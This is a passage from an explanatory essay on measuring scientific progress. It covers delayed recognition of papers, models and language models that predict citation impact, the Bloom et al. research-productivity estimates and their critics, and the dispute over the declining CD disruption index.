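The interest often comes from another field. For about 80 per cent of the 1,000 papers with the highest *B*, at least three-quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of a split in a karate club went almost unnoticed for 30 years, until network researchers began using its data to test their methods.

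A late burst of citations doesn't always mean late recognition. Niels Bohr replied to Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen within months, and John Bell built his theorem on their argument in 1964. Statisticians were using Pearson's method, now called principal component analysis, long before 2002. Of the 15 papers with the highest *B*, 13 began their citation bursts in 1994 or later, which suggests that online archives and the growth of the literature contributed to the bursts.

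A high *B* also doesn't mean that a paper is very important. The invented paper with a *B* of 45 would rank in the top 1 per cent, which starts at about 33. Ke and colleagues found no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and other papers, so the number of sleeping beauties depends on the threshold. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) reported that of 989,205 physics papers with no citations in their first five years, only 52 averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years. Using other criteria, *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) estimated that a neglected paper has about a one in 1,000 chance of later taking off. Few sleeping beauties would pass a high threshold for importance, so they probably add little to a count of big insights.

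Shorter delays in recognition affect more of the important papers. In a study by Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan, summarised by Social Science Space, highly novel papers had 40 per cent higher odds than comparable papers of being among the most-cited 1 per cent in their field and year. According to VoxEU, this advantage appears only from the fourth year after publication, and for moderately novel papers it takes at least nine years. Citation counts taken after two or three years are therefore biased against novel papers.

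### Predicting importance early

If researchers could tell early which discoveries will prove important, they could fill the gap in recent counts without waiting. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, tried to predict a paper's citations from its first few years. In their model, the chance of another citation depends on the paper's appeal to other scientists, the citations it already has, and its age. The total after *t* years is

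citations = *m*(*e*^(*λ*Φ((ln *t* − *μ*)/*σ*)) − 1)

where *λ* measures the paper's appeal, *μ* how soon its citations arrive, and *σ* how long they keep coming. The constant *m* is 30, roughly the number of references in a typical paper, and Φ is a curve that climbs from 0 to 1. Over a paper's whole life the total comes to 30(*e*^*λ* − 1), which is about 52 citations when *λ* is 1, 192 when it is 2 and 573 when it is 3. A modest error in *λ* thus becomes a large error for an important paper.

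Wang and his co-authors fitted the model to the first five years of citations for *Physical Review* papers from the 1960s and tested its predictions against the next 25. At year 30, 93.5 per cent of the papers had totals within the predicted range, though this is easier to achieve when the range is wide. Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014), in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"*, repeated the analysis and found enormous errors for 14.75 per cent of papers. They predicted later citations more accurately by simply using a paper's early citations as a guide. The model's creators replied that the errors came from overfitting and that standard statistical methods prevent it.

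Even a corrected version would have trouble with the most important papers. *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited* (Reia and Fontanari, 2021) tested several models on 4,669 physics papers from 1960 to 1968, using each paper's first ten years of citations to predict its total at year 50. For about a third of the papers, the best prediction was that nobody would ever cite them again. The models did worst on a group of 374 papers that were slow to gain citations, where even the best model was off by about 40 per cent on average. By the paper's figures, this group contained roughly half of the most-cited tenth of all the papers, yet after two years its citations looked no different from the rest. The test was also fairly easy, because every paper had received at least ten citations in its first five years.

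Weis and Jacobson (2021), in *Learning on knowledge graph dynamics provides an early warning of impactful research*, used machine learning to look for early signs of influence in the network that connects publications. They defined high-impact papers as the top 5 per cent by age-adjusted centrality in that network. MIT News reports that, in a retrospective test, their system identified every pioneering paper on an expert list of key biotechnologies, sometimes within a year of publication. This shows that the system misses few important papers, but its usefulness also depends on how many false alarms it raises. If it flagged 5 per cent of 100,000 papers, very few of those 5,000 could be the foundation of a new technology.

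Researchers have more recently turned to language models. *LLM4Impact* (2026) combines a paper's text with data about its place in the literature to predict its citations over the next five years. Its average error on held-out papers was 0.710, about 10 per cent lower than the best earlier result of 0.790, and it still performed best on papers from later years than its training data. Language models without special training generally did much worse. *MIRAI* (2026), which also trains on older papers and tests on newer ones, forecasts up to five years ahead. Both horizons are too short to cover discoveries that take decades to gain recognition.

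Tests on older papers have a different weakness, because a language model may already have been trained on text about those papers' later success. *SciImpact* (2026) finds that models given only titles and abstracts predict citations about equally well for papers from every period between 2001 and 2020, but a correct answer about a paper from 2005 may be recalled rather than predicted.

*Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) avoids this problem by using more than two million papers that came out after its five models finished training. It measures how improbable a paper's text is according to each model. Reviewers disagreed more about papers with more improbable text, and editors took longer over them. The measure could help identify discoveries that open new questions, but it's too early to know how important papers this recent will be.

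Language models acting as reviewers seem to share some human blind spots. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) found that human and AI reviewers tend to give lower scores to papers that later redirect their field. The two models tested reached an F1 score of about 0.52 to 0.53 at identifying hits, meaning papers in the most-cited 1 per cent, at their more lenient cut-offs. F1 combines the share of flagged papers that are hits with the share of hits that the model flags, and a perfect score is 1. The sample deliberately included hits that human reviewers had missed, so the result may not apply to ordinary submissions. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a model's scores for correctness predicted which of 41 accounting papers would reach a leading journal, but its scores for originality and significance did not.

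AI could make the undercount worse. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, tested models on 40 questions from newly accepted papers. When asked for a judgement, GPT-6-Astra correctly classed 98 per cent of the questions as unstudied, but only 8 per cent of its ordinary answers stated this plainly. Building the answer from the model's judgement and separate checks of the cited papers raised the figure to 95 per cent. Someone who relied on the ordinary answers to count new ideas would miss most of them.

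### Mistaken first impressions

Early judgements of some of the most influential AI papers have been wrong. In 2013 the International Conference on Learning Representations rejected the first paper on word2vec, a method that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google developed to represent words as lists of numbers. Researchers quickly adopted the method anyway, and ten years later NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave a companion paper its Test of Time award.

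"Attention Is All You Need" (2017), which introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, had an easier start. NeurIPS accepted it but gave that year's best-paper awards to other papers. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) uses it as a standard example of a paper that changed its field's direction. In both cases, recognition took only a few years, much less than the typical wait for a Nobel Prize.

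Scientists also celebrate results that don't last. Johannes Fibiger won the 1926 Nobel Prize in medicine for showing that a parasitic worm causes stomach cancer in rats. Later researchers traced the growths mainly to a lack of vitamin A and doubted that they were cancer at all. A count made in 1930 would have included Fibiger's discovery, but one made today would not. Recent counts probably contain a few such mistakes, which offset some of the insights they miss. Dividing by the share normally recognised magnifies these mistakes. In the example above, a single false entry for the latest decade would add five insights to the corrected total.

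## Research productivity: more researchers for each step of progress

The recognition lag matters less for progress that people can measure as it happens, such as transistors per chip or wheat yield per acre. Economists have compared these measures with the amount of research behind them to estimate how research productivity has changed, though they can't count big insights this way.

### The method

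In the best-known study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, used this definition:

research productivity = yearly growth rate of the technology ÷ effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the average income of college-educated workers. According to an OECD review, it differs from a headcount because laboratories also buy equipment and materials. Suppose chip makers spend $1 billion a year on research when college-educated workers earn an average of $50,000, and later spend $10 billion a year when those workers earn $100,000. Spending rises tenfold, but the effective number of researchers rises fivefold, from 20,000 to 100,000. If chips still improve at the same percentage rate, research productivity has fallen by four-fifths.

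In principle, dividing by wages also adjusts for talent. When a firm hires less able researchers and pays them less, each one adds less to the effective number of researchers.

Bloom and colleagues define an "idea" as whatever improves a technology by a fixed percentage. They concede in their 2017 working paper that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. They are therefore not counting big insights, since a thousand small refinements count as much as one great discovery if they have the same total effect.

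### Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which corresponds to continuous growth of 35 per cent a year. Bloom and colleagues treated this rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. They added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, and found that the effective number of researchers had risen 18-fold. Since the growth rate stayed the same, research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 per cent a year, halving every ten years.

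The size of the fall in research productivity depends on which spending is counted, because semiconductor firms also research other things. Semiconductors accounted for 75 per cent of Intel's patents in 1970 but 8 per cent in 2010. When Bloom and colleagues counted only the share of each firm's research that matched its share of semiconductor patents, the estimated fall shrank from a factor of 18 to a factor of 8. A broader measure raised it to 26. For Intel alone the factor was 347, but Intel did 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the company's own growth.

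### Crops, medicine, firms and the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity declined in almost every other case they studied. Where the table gives a range, they used more than one measure of research effort or, for firms, of growth.

| Area | Period | Yearly change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% |
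| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −4.4% to −7.3% |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | +1.3% to −3.4% |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% |
| Cancer, all types | 1975–2006 | −0.6% to −5.1% |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | −6.8% to −10.1% |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | −3.7% to −7.2% |
| Stock-market-listed US firms | three decades | −4.5% to −14.5% |
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% |

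"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress against cancer and heart disease by the years of life saved through lower death rates, and research effort by the number of publications or clinical trials on the disease. Productivity in cancer research fell by a factor of only 1.2 per publication but 4.8 per clinical trial. Productivity rose until the mid-1980s before it fell. In 1985, more than eight years of life were saved per 100,000 people for each cancer trial, and by 2006 the figure was just over one. Ideas in a field may therefore become easier to find for a while before they become harder to find.

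The data on firms cover a wider range of industries but measure ideas less directly. Bloom and colleagues compared research spending with growth in sales, stock-market value, employment and sales per worker. Among the 469 firms they could follow over three decades, research productivity measured by sales growth fell by an average factor of 9.2, and it rose at only about 12 per cent of them. Some of this decline would occur even without a shortage of ideas, because successful small firms usually grow more slowly, in percentage terms, once they are large.

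"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress in the whole US economy by the growth of total factor productivity. Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Most of the fall comes from the extra research, and slower growth in total factor productivity accounts for a factor of less than two. At this rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

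### The growth equation

The theory behind these estimates dates from 1995, when Charles Jones revised a model by Paul Romer, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics. In a general form, the equation is

dA/dt = *θ* · *L^λ* · *A^φ*

- *A* is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the amount by which it improves each year.
- *L* is the number of researchers.
- *λ* (lambda) measures how much additional researchers add. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work.
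- *φ* (phi) measures how existing technology affects further research. It is positive if past advances help, as when engineers use computers to design better chips. It is negative if they make further progress harder on balance, as in fishing out, where researchers find the easiest ideas first.
- *θ* (theta) stands for everything else that affects how productive research is.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage rate of growth:

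growth rate of *A* = *θ* · *L^λ* · *A*^(*φ* − 1)

Romer set both *λ* and *φ* to 1. The last term then equals 1 however advanced technology becomes, so a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth forever, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate. Jones pointed out that the number of US scientists and engineers in research had risen from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987, but the growth rate had not risen anywhere near fivefold.

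If *φ* is less than 1, the last term shrinks as technology advances. With a *φ* of 0.5, for example, it falls by half when *A* quadruples, and it takes twice as many researchers to restore the old growth rate (if *λ* is 1). Growth stays steady only if the number of researchers rises fast enough to cancel the shrinkage, which means that

growth rate of *A* = *λ* × growth rate of *L* ÷ (1 − *φ*)

In this example, 2 per cent growth in technology requires 1 per cent more researchers every year. Steady exponential growth therefore needs a growing number of researchers even when *φ* is positive, meaning that past discoveries make research easier.

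Bloom and colleagues set *λ* to 1 and estimated 1 − *φ*, which they call *β* (beta), by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of the technology. For chips, 7 per cent divided by 35 per cent gives a *β* of 0.2. For the whole economy, they got 3.4. Each doubling of *A* cuts research productivity by a factor of 2^*β*, which is how the last column of the next table is calculated.

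| | *β* | *φ* | Researchers needed to keep up the growth rate after technology doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.15 times as many |
| Listed US firms (sales) | 1.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 times as many |
| US economy | 3.4 | −2.4 | 10.6 times as many |
| Corn yields (lower estimate) | 4.5 | −3.5 | 23 times as many |

Diminishing returns are therefore much milder in chips than in the whole economy, even though research productivity fell faster in chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled more than 20 times in 43 years, so small losses in research productivity with each doubling added up, while total factor productivity doubled less than twice in 85 years. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips was so strong that firms kept adding researchers despite the falling returns. Forecasters of automated research use a related number, the returns to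 research (*r*), which is roughly the inverse of *β*. It would be about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the economy.

The comparison depends partly on units. Doubling the output a country gets from its workers and machines is a much bigger achievement than doubling the number of transistors on a chip, so it is less surprising that it takes much more research. The value of *λ* matters less. When Bloom and colleagues lowered it to 0.75 to allow for duplicated work, research productivity in the whole economy still fell by 4.1 per cent a year, although the slight decline in cancer research productivity per publication became a slight rise.

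### Harder by what standard?

In *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, DeLong (2017) asked why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), gives a hypothetical example in which the choice of measure reverses the result. A fixed number of researchers raise wheat yields by 3 per cent in 1970, when an acre produces 100 bushels, and by 2 per cent in 2010, when it produces about 270. Their productivity falls by a third if measured by percentage growth, but rises by 80 per cent if measured by bushels added per acre, from 3 in 1970 to 5.4 in 2010.

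The result for Moore's law reverses if we assume that each idea adds a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage. On that assumption, Guzey and colleagues calculate that research productivity in chips rose about 64,000-fold from 1971 to 2014. In *Draft for comment*, the writer Jason Crawford makes the same point with an imagined company that doubles its sales every year. One year it has five salespeople, who each bring in $1 million, and the next year it has ten, who do equally well. Dividing the growth rate of 100 per cent by the number of salespeople would suggest that each is half as productive as the year before, even though each sells just as much.

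However, research productivity in the whole economy still falls when gains are measured in absolute amounts instead of percentages. Bloom and colleagues estimate that total factor productivity roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, so a given percentage gain was worth about three times as much in absolute terms by the end. A 41-fold fall in percentage terms is therefore about a 14-fold fall in absolute terms. For corn, the same calculation turns the lower estimate of a 12-fold fall into a sevenfold one. In general, the absolute gain per researcher falls whenever *β* is above 1. DeLong's question therefore matters a great deal for chips and the typical listed firm, but much less for crops and the whole economy.

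Guzey and colleagues also object that Bloom and colleagues changed benchmarks between fields. Bloom and colleagues measured percentage growth for crop yields, although yields grew by roughly constant amounts, but absolute gains for life expectancy. The benchmarks are inconsistent, but using percentages for life expectancy too would have shown a steeper decline in medicine and strengthened the conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find. Guzey and colleagues get a 1.2-fold rise in medical research productivity only by assuming that each extra year of life takes more ideas than the one before, which builds the growing difficulty into the definition of an idea.

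In a reply printed with the critique, Bloom and his co-authors agreed that ideas have no natural unit and said they focus on exponential growth because it underlies rising living standards. They argued that if some technologies improve only by constant amounts while research grows exponentially, exponential growth must be even harder to achieve. This answers the objection to their calculations, but it doesn't justify their telling the general public, in a management magazine, that "unique, original, and untapped ideas" are becoming more expensive to find.

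### Objections to the data

Guzey and colleagues doubt that studies of single technologies can settle the general question. An economist a century ago might have studied mechanical gears or vacuum tubes and correctly found diminishing returns without foreseeing transistors. In an interview, Bloom similarly called it obvious that individual areas slow down and asked whether enough new fields appear to compensate. He and his co-authors included the case studies mainly to test a rival theory, in which research on each product stays equally productive while the number of products grows. Any general claim about ideas therefore depends mostly on the figures for the whole economy.

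Those figures depend on total factor productivity, which Guzey and colleagues consider useless as a measure of innovation. US total factor productivity fell by about 2 per cent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields grew by 16 per cent and life expectancy increased by 2.6 years. In Italy it was lower in 2019 than in 1970, though nobody believes that Italian technology went backward over that period. Total factor productivity also misses much of the value of free products such as Wikipedia, which has almost no revenue and helped drive printed encyclopaedias out of business.

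These examples are good reasons not to use total factor productivity as a yearly measure of innovation. They weaken the long-run result less, because the decline comes mainly from the 23-fold rise in research effort. For research productivity to have stayed constant, technology would have to be improving 23 times as fast as in the 1930s. If it improved by 2 per cent a year then, that would mean 46 per cent a year now. Unmeasured benefits from the internet could make the true decline much smaller than 41-fold, but they would have to be enormous to eliminate it.

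The input side is open to question too. Guzey and colleagues constructed a case in which Moore's law became easier to sustain:

1. Count only research on semiconductors. This reduces the 18-fold increase in researchers to eightfold, as Bloom and colleagues found themselves.
2. Suppose half of that research now concerns other uses of semiconductors, such as solar cells. The increase falls to fourfold.
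3. Suppose the best engineers have moved to software and the typical chip researcher has a quarter as many ideas. The increase disappears.
4. Suppose large, ageing firms make it twice as hard to get an idea into production. Adjusting for this cuts the effective number of researchers to half its original level.

Only the first of these adjustments is based on industry measurements. Guzey and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that the number of researchers needed really stayed constant. In their reply, Bloom and his co-authors asked whether anyone believes that, after adjusting for quality, as many researchers worldwide were working on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005.

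But the third step exposes a weakness in the method, because dividing spending by wages corrects for talent only if pay rises in line with ability. Steve Wozniak, who went on to design Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, when the average man with a college degree earned $20,516. If he was many times as productive as a typical engineer, his pay didn't reflect it. When such people leave an industry, its measured research productivity falls even if the remaining ideas are no harder to find.

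### Harder is not the same as running out

The growth equation sets no limit on how far technology can advance. With a fixed number of researchers and a *φ* below 1, *A* keeps rising, but each doubling takes 2^*β* times as long as the one before. For chips, a doubling that took two years would be followed by one that took 2.3 years and another that took 2.6. For the whole economy, each doubling would take more than ten times as long as the last. Progress would slow severely, but the stock of ideas would never run out. The estimates of *β* don't test whether a limit exists, because Bloom and colleagues assumed an equation without one.

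Growth need not slow down if research effort grows fast enough. Crawford stresses that the equation explains how growth has stayed exponential even as ideas have become harder to find. If increasing difficulty were the only force, he adds, progress would have been fastest in prehistory. Instead, growth accelerated over thousands of years, was roughly exponential for the past 150, and has slowed in the past 50. Any explanation of the recent slowdown must therefore identify something that changed in the mid-twentieth century.

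In *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander went further and argued that we should expect exponentially growing effort to produce only constant progress by default. He calculated that if progress had kept up with the number of researchers, which was 25 times its 1930 level, the economy would be growing by about 50 per cent a year, and someone who earned $30,000 in 2000 would have earned about $50 million in 2018. He also estimated that the ancient Greek world had about a thousandth as many scientists as the modern West. Greek scholars still measured the Earth and founded systematic geometry, and he doubts that we make a thousand times as many great discoveries as they did.

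The comparison with Greece relies on a rough guess about the number of scientists and a judgement about which discoveries were great, but the argument doesn't need much precision. Price's conjecture that a field's stature grows with the logarithm of its size leads to a similar expectation. If research productivity has been falling for most of the history of science, its fall since 1930 is no sign that big discoveries are about to run out, because people would have seen the same trend long before many of the greatest ones. But Alexander's default describes what happens while effort grows exponentially, so it doesn't guarantee continued growth.

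That condition is getting harder to meet. US research effort grew by 4.3 per cent a year from the 1930s, much faster than the population, but a country can't keep raising the share of its people and money that it devotes to research. As Crawford notes, the equation ties long-run growth to population growth. If effort grew by only 1 per cent a year, a *β* of 3.4 would eventually give total factor productivity growth of about 0.3 per cent a year, compared with a historical average of around 1.5 per cent.

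Crawford expects better tools, from software to space telescopes, to help researchers compensate. But the estimates of *φ* already include the effect of tools that past progress supplied, and *φ* for the whole economy is still well below zero. To change the outlook, tools would have to improve research more than they did in the past. AI systems that do research themselves might do this.

### Evidence that ideas have not become harder to find

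Since 2025, economists with access to confidential US Census data have challenged the link between slow growth and scarce ideas. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) matched patents to records of US firms from 1977 to 2021. They found the same divergence as Bloom and colleagues, as research inputs tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. But they separated two steps that Bloom and colleagues had combined, the step from research to ideas and the step from ideas to growth.

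Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. They fell only among publicly listed firms, and even there citations and breakthrough patents per dollar rose. Fort and colleagues also found that a 10 per cent increase in a firm's research spending was associated with about 2.6 per cent more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.8 per cent more by the mid-2010s. These are correlations, but a shrinking supply of ideas should have weakened them over time.

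They found no weakening of the second step either. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship was strongest in the most recent years. The part of growth that patents do not predict did decline. After about 2002, conditions common to all firms held growth back. As one possible cause, Fort and colleagues mention that firms may now benefit less from ideas developed elsewhere, which would complicate the claim in their title.

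These results conflict with Bloom and colleagues' estimate of *φ* for the whole economy, which was −2.4. If a patent represents one new idea, patents per unit of research correspond to dA/dt divided by *L*, which rises with technology only if *φ* is above zero. But *φ* could be between 0 and 1, as it is for chips, and exponential growth would then still need more and more researchers. Rising patents per dollar are therefore evidence against severe diminishing returns, but they don't show that a constant research effort is enough for exponential growth, as Romer assumed.

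The main doubt is whether patents are a stable measure of ideas. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 to 12 per cent over the period as information and service firms took over, so the rise in patents per dollar may partly reflect the spread of software patenting, as with Kelly and colleagues' third wave. Fort and colleagues reply that a flood of trivial patents would have weakened the link between patents and growth. That argument is persuasive about average quality but has little bearing on ideas that nobody patents, which Fort and colleagues acknowledge could be more important for growth and increasingly hard to find.

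Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on patents. They find that in US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, the effect of additional research on a firm's productivity rose sharply. Yet productivity growth across the economy stagnated. Their explanation is that research has become better at producing useful ideas, but those ideas also make rivals' technology obsolete sooner. A high return for one firm may therefore overstate progress in the whole industry. If a firm develops a process slightly better than a rival's three-year-old one, it may gain the rival's customers, but society gains only the slight improvement.

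Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* blames markets instead. It argues that researchers still produce valuable innovations at historical rates, but that these innovations face greater barriers to commercial use. Fort and colleagues' data support the claim about innovation better than the claim about markets, since firms that patented more still grew faster than those that patented less. If innovations are now less likely to reach commercial use, the problem probably lies in how ideas spread between firms, or in how easily the most innovative firms can expand.

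Falling productivity could also be temporary. Fort and colleagues cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who show that average research productivity declines while workers with different abilities move from production into research, and stops declining once the shift is over. By that account, some of the fall since 1930 came from expanding the research workforce so quickly, and would have occurred even if ideas had not become harder to find.

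## Disruptiveness: the citation evidence and the dispute over it

Growth rates and patent counts don't distinguish research that overturns earlier ideas from research that refines them. The CD index is meant to do this using only citations. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used it to argue that papers and patents had become far less disruptive since the mid-twentieth century. Newspapers around the world reported the finding, and the Trump administration cited it in a policy paper on science. In August 2026 *Nature*, which had published the study, printed a critique that attributes much of the decline to gaps in databases, together with a reply.

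### How the index works

If a paper replaces earlier work, later researchers should cite it without also citing the work it drew on. If it strengthens the earlier work, they should tend to cite both. To calculate a paper's score, researchers collect the relevant papers from a set period, usually the five years after publication, and sort them into three groups:

- *F*: papers that cite the work but none of its references.
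- *B*: papers that cite both the work and at least one of its references.
- *R*: papers that cite at least one of its references but not the work itself.

CD index = (*F* − *B*) ÷ (*F* + *B* + *R*)

With an *F* of 10, a *B* of 5 and an *R* of 5, the score is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25. Scores range from 1, when everyone who cites the work ignores its references and nobody cites those references separately, to −1, when everyone cites the work and its references together. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper on a method for calculating electronic structure, which relies on established theorems, scores −0.22. Both papers led to Nobel Prizes.

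The calculation only works if the database contains the work's references. If they were missing in the example above, all 15 papers that cite the work would fall under *F*, and *B* and *R* would be empty, so the score would rise from 0.25 to 15 ÷ 15, or 1.

### The reported decline

Park, Leahey and Funk studied 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 in Web of Science, a commercial citation database, and 3.9 million US patents. They then repeated the analysis on 20 million papers from four other databases. Average scores fell in every field, and these were the smallest and largest percentage declines:

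| | Average at the start | Average in 2010 | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in the social sciences (from 1945) | 0.52 | 0.04 | 91.9% |
| Papers in the physical sciences (from 1945) | 0.36 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Patents in computers and communications (from 1980) | 0.30 | 0.06 | 78.7% |
| Patents in drugs and medicine (from 1980) | 0.38 | 0.03 | 91.5% |

The decline was steepest in the early years, and for patents it began to level off between 2000 and 2005. Park, Leahey and Funk thought the similar declines across fields counted against the idea that researchers were using up the easy discoveries, since different fields would be unlikely to run out at the same pace. That inference is reasonable if the scores are accurate, but a change in record-keeping or citation habits across all fields would also produce similar declines.

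They looked for the same trend in the wording of titles, which doesn't depend on citations. The ratio of different words to total words fell by 76.5 to 88 per cent for papers, depending on the field, and by 32.5 to 81 per cent for patents. Verbs such as "produce", "form" and "make" gave way to verbs such as "improve", "enhance" and "use". The change in verbs fits a shift toward refinement, though it may partly reflect fashion. The fall in the ratio is harder to interpret, because a larger set of titles repeats common words more often, which lowers the ratio by itself. A fair comparison needs samples of the same size.

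### Works with no recorded references

In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found that 972,161 of the papers and 142,362 of the patents in Park, Leahey and Funk's study had a score of exactly 1. The study's charts of how many works had each score left these out because a fault in the plotting software dropped the highest values, but the yearly averages included them.

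Only 4 to 5 per cent of the works scored 1, but most of the others scored so close to zero that this small group can dominate the average. In a hypothetical example, 20 per cent of early papers score 1 and the rest average 0.05, so the overall average is 0.24. If only 2 per cent of later papers score 1, the overall average falls by about 70 per cent, to about 0.07, even though the rest still average 0.05.

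When Holst and colleagues removed every work with a score of 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents. Of the works with that score, 97 per cent of the papers in SciSciNet, a free database, and 78 per cent of the patents had no recorded references. Holst and colleagues looked up the original documents for a random sample of 100 of these papers and 100 of these patents, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work. False scores of 1 became rarer as databases improved, so they concluded that the well-known downward curves reflect the quality of the records.

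Park, Leahey and Funk had tried to rule out such problems with a regression that controlled for the number of references. It assumed that each additional reference changes the expected score by the same amount, but the score jumps to 1 when the list is empty. To allow for the jump, Holst and colleagues added a dummy variable, which equals 1 for works without recorded references and 0 for all others. The regression then explained 95 per cent of the variation in papers' scores, up from 15 per cent. The estimated decline shrank from 0.16 to 0.04 for papers (to 2011) and from 0.37 to 0.16 for patents (to 2010). By the critics' estimate, then, about a quarter of the decline in papers and more than two-fifths of the decline in patents remained.

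### The exchange in *Nature*

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, ran the regression with the dummy variable on their original data and still found a decline of 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010 and 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. Both declines are statistically significant, but with more than 22 million papers almost any difference would be. The original averages for papers had fallen by 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences, so roughly a fifth of that drop remains. About half of the original drop for patents remains.

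To show that the decline of 0.082 since 1945 is large in practice, Park and colleagues compared it with the gap between the average paper, which scores 0.040, and the average Nobel-winning paper, which scores 0.131. But a decline nearly as large as that gap implies that the average paper of 1945 was almost as disruptive as a Nobel-winning one. It is more plausible that something besides originality affects the index.

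Their criticism of SciSciNet is stronger. Holst and colleagues' sample from this database included at least 2.8 million editorials, obituaries, letters and similar items, 1.5 million books and proceedings, and 254,000 reviews of products and works of art. It also contained 456 *For Dummies* guides and books from the *Captain Underpants* children's series. Such items usually have no references in the original, and their share of the sample fell from 40 per cent in 1945 to 8 per cent in 2010. The falling number of works without references in SciSciNet may therefore be due more to a changing mix of documents than to better records.

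The sample of 100 papers is also weak evidence about Web of Science. Park and colleagues found 48 of them there, and 45 had properly recorded references. Their study had excluded the other three anyway, two because they were not in English and one because it was not a research article. Yet works with a score of 1 clearly contributed to the decline in Web of Science too. Removing them nearly flattened the curve, and only a small part of the original decline remains in Park and colleagues' own regression.

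They also defended including works without references because some of these opened up new subjects, such as Dennis Gabor's 1948 paper on holography and Leo Kanner's 1943 description of autism. A 1985 paper on the geometry of cutting paper states that no references on the topic seem to exist. But in the critics' samples, at most seven papers and two patents out of 100 actually cited nothing. If the proportion is similar elsewhere, including all works listed without references gives the maximum score to many ordinary papers in order to keep a few original ones.

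Another disagreement concerns a test in which Park, Leahey and Funk shuffled citations at random, leaving each work with as many references and citations as before. Holst and colleagues found that the average score fell almost as much in the shuffled data as in the real data. They attributed this to works without references, which keep their score of 1 however the other citations are shuffled. Park and colleagues replied that shuffling also preserves most of *R*, so the two averages should fall together for that reason alone. When they left *R* out of the formula, scores fell in the real data but stayed flat in the shuffled data.

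That result doesn't show how much of the real decline comes from changing citation habits. In a large random network, very few papers cite both a given paper and one of its references, so *B* is close to zero and the shuffled score stays close to 1 however science changes. Park and colleagues acknowledge this in a note.

Both sides have conceded something. Park and colleagues accept that the plotting fault affected two panels of one figure, but stress that it affected none of their calculations. The critics called database errors the "hidden drivers" of the decline in their preprint, but the title of their *Nature* article says that such errors "can partially drive" it. In a statement from VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, his colleague Vincent Ginis said that the correction doesn't show science becoming more groundbreaking. He also said that almost the entire reported decline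 disappears, whereas INSEAD, the business school where Park teaches, describes the remaining decline as large.

Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because Web of Science doesn't allow researchers to share its data. Holst and colleagues tried to reconstruct the original dataset, but Funk told *The Economist* that they had done so improperly. In *Disruption eruption*, Curry and Waltman (2026) criticise the reliance on closed data and the three years *Nature* took to publish the critique, but don't take a side. They note that Holst and colleagues have since posted a further reply online. For papers, the evidence so far suggests that works without recorded references caused most of the reported decline, and that a smaller decline remains when those works are excluded.

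### Longer reference lists

The remaining decline may not reflect a change in originality either. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, argue that scores would have fallen even with perfect records. Citation inflation is the growth in citations as scientists publish more papers and cite more in each one. In the database they studied, the average paper had 9 references in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s. A longer reference list is more likely to include a famous paper that many others cite, which makes *R* larger.

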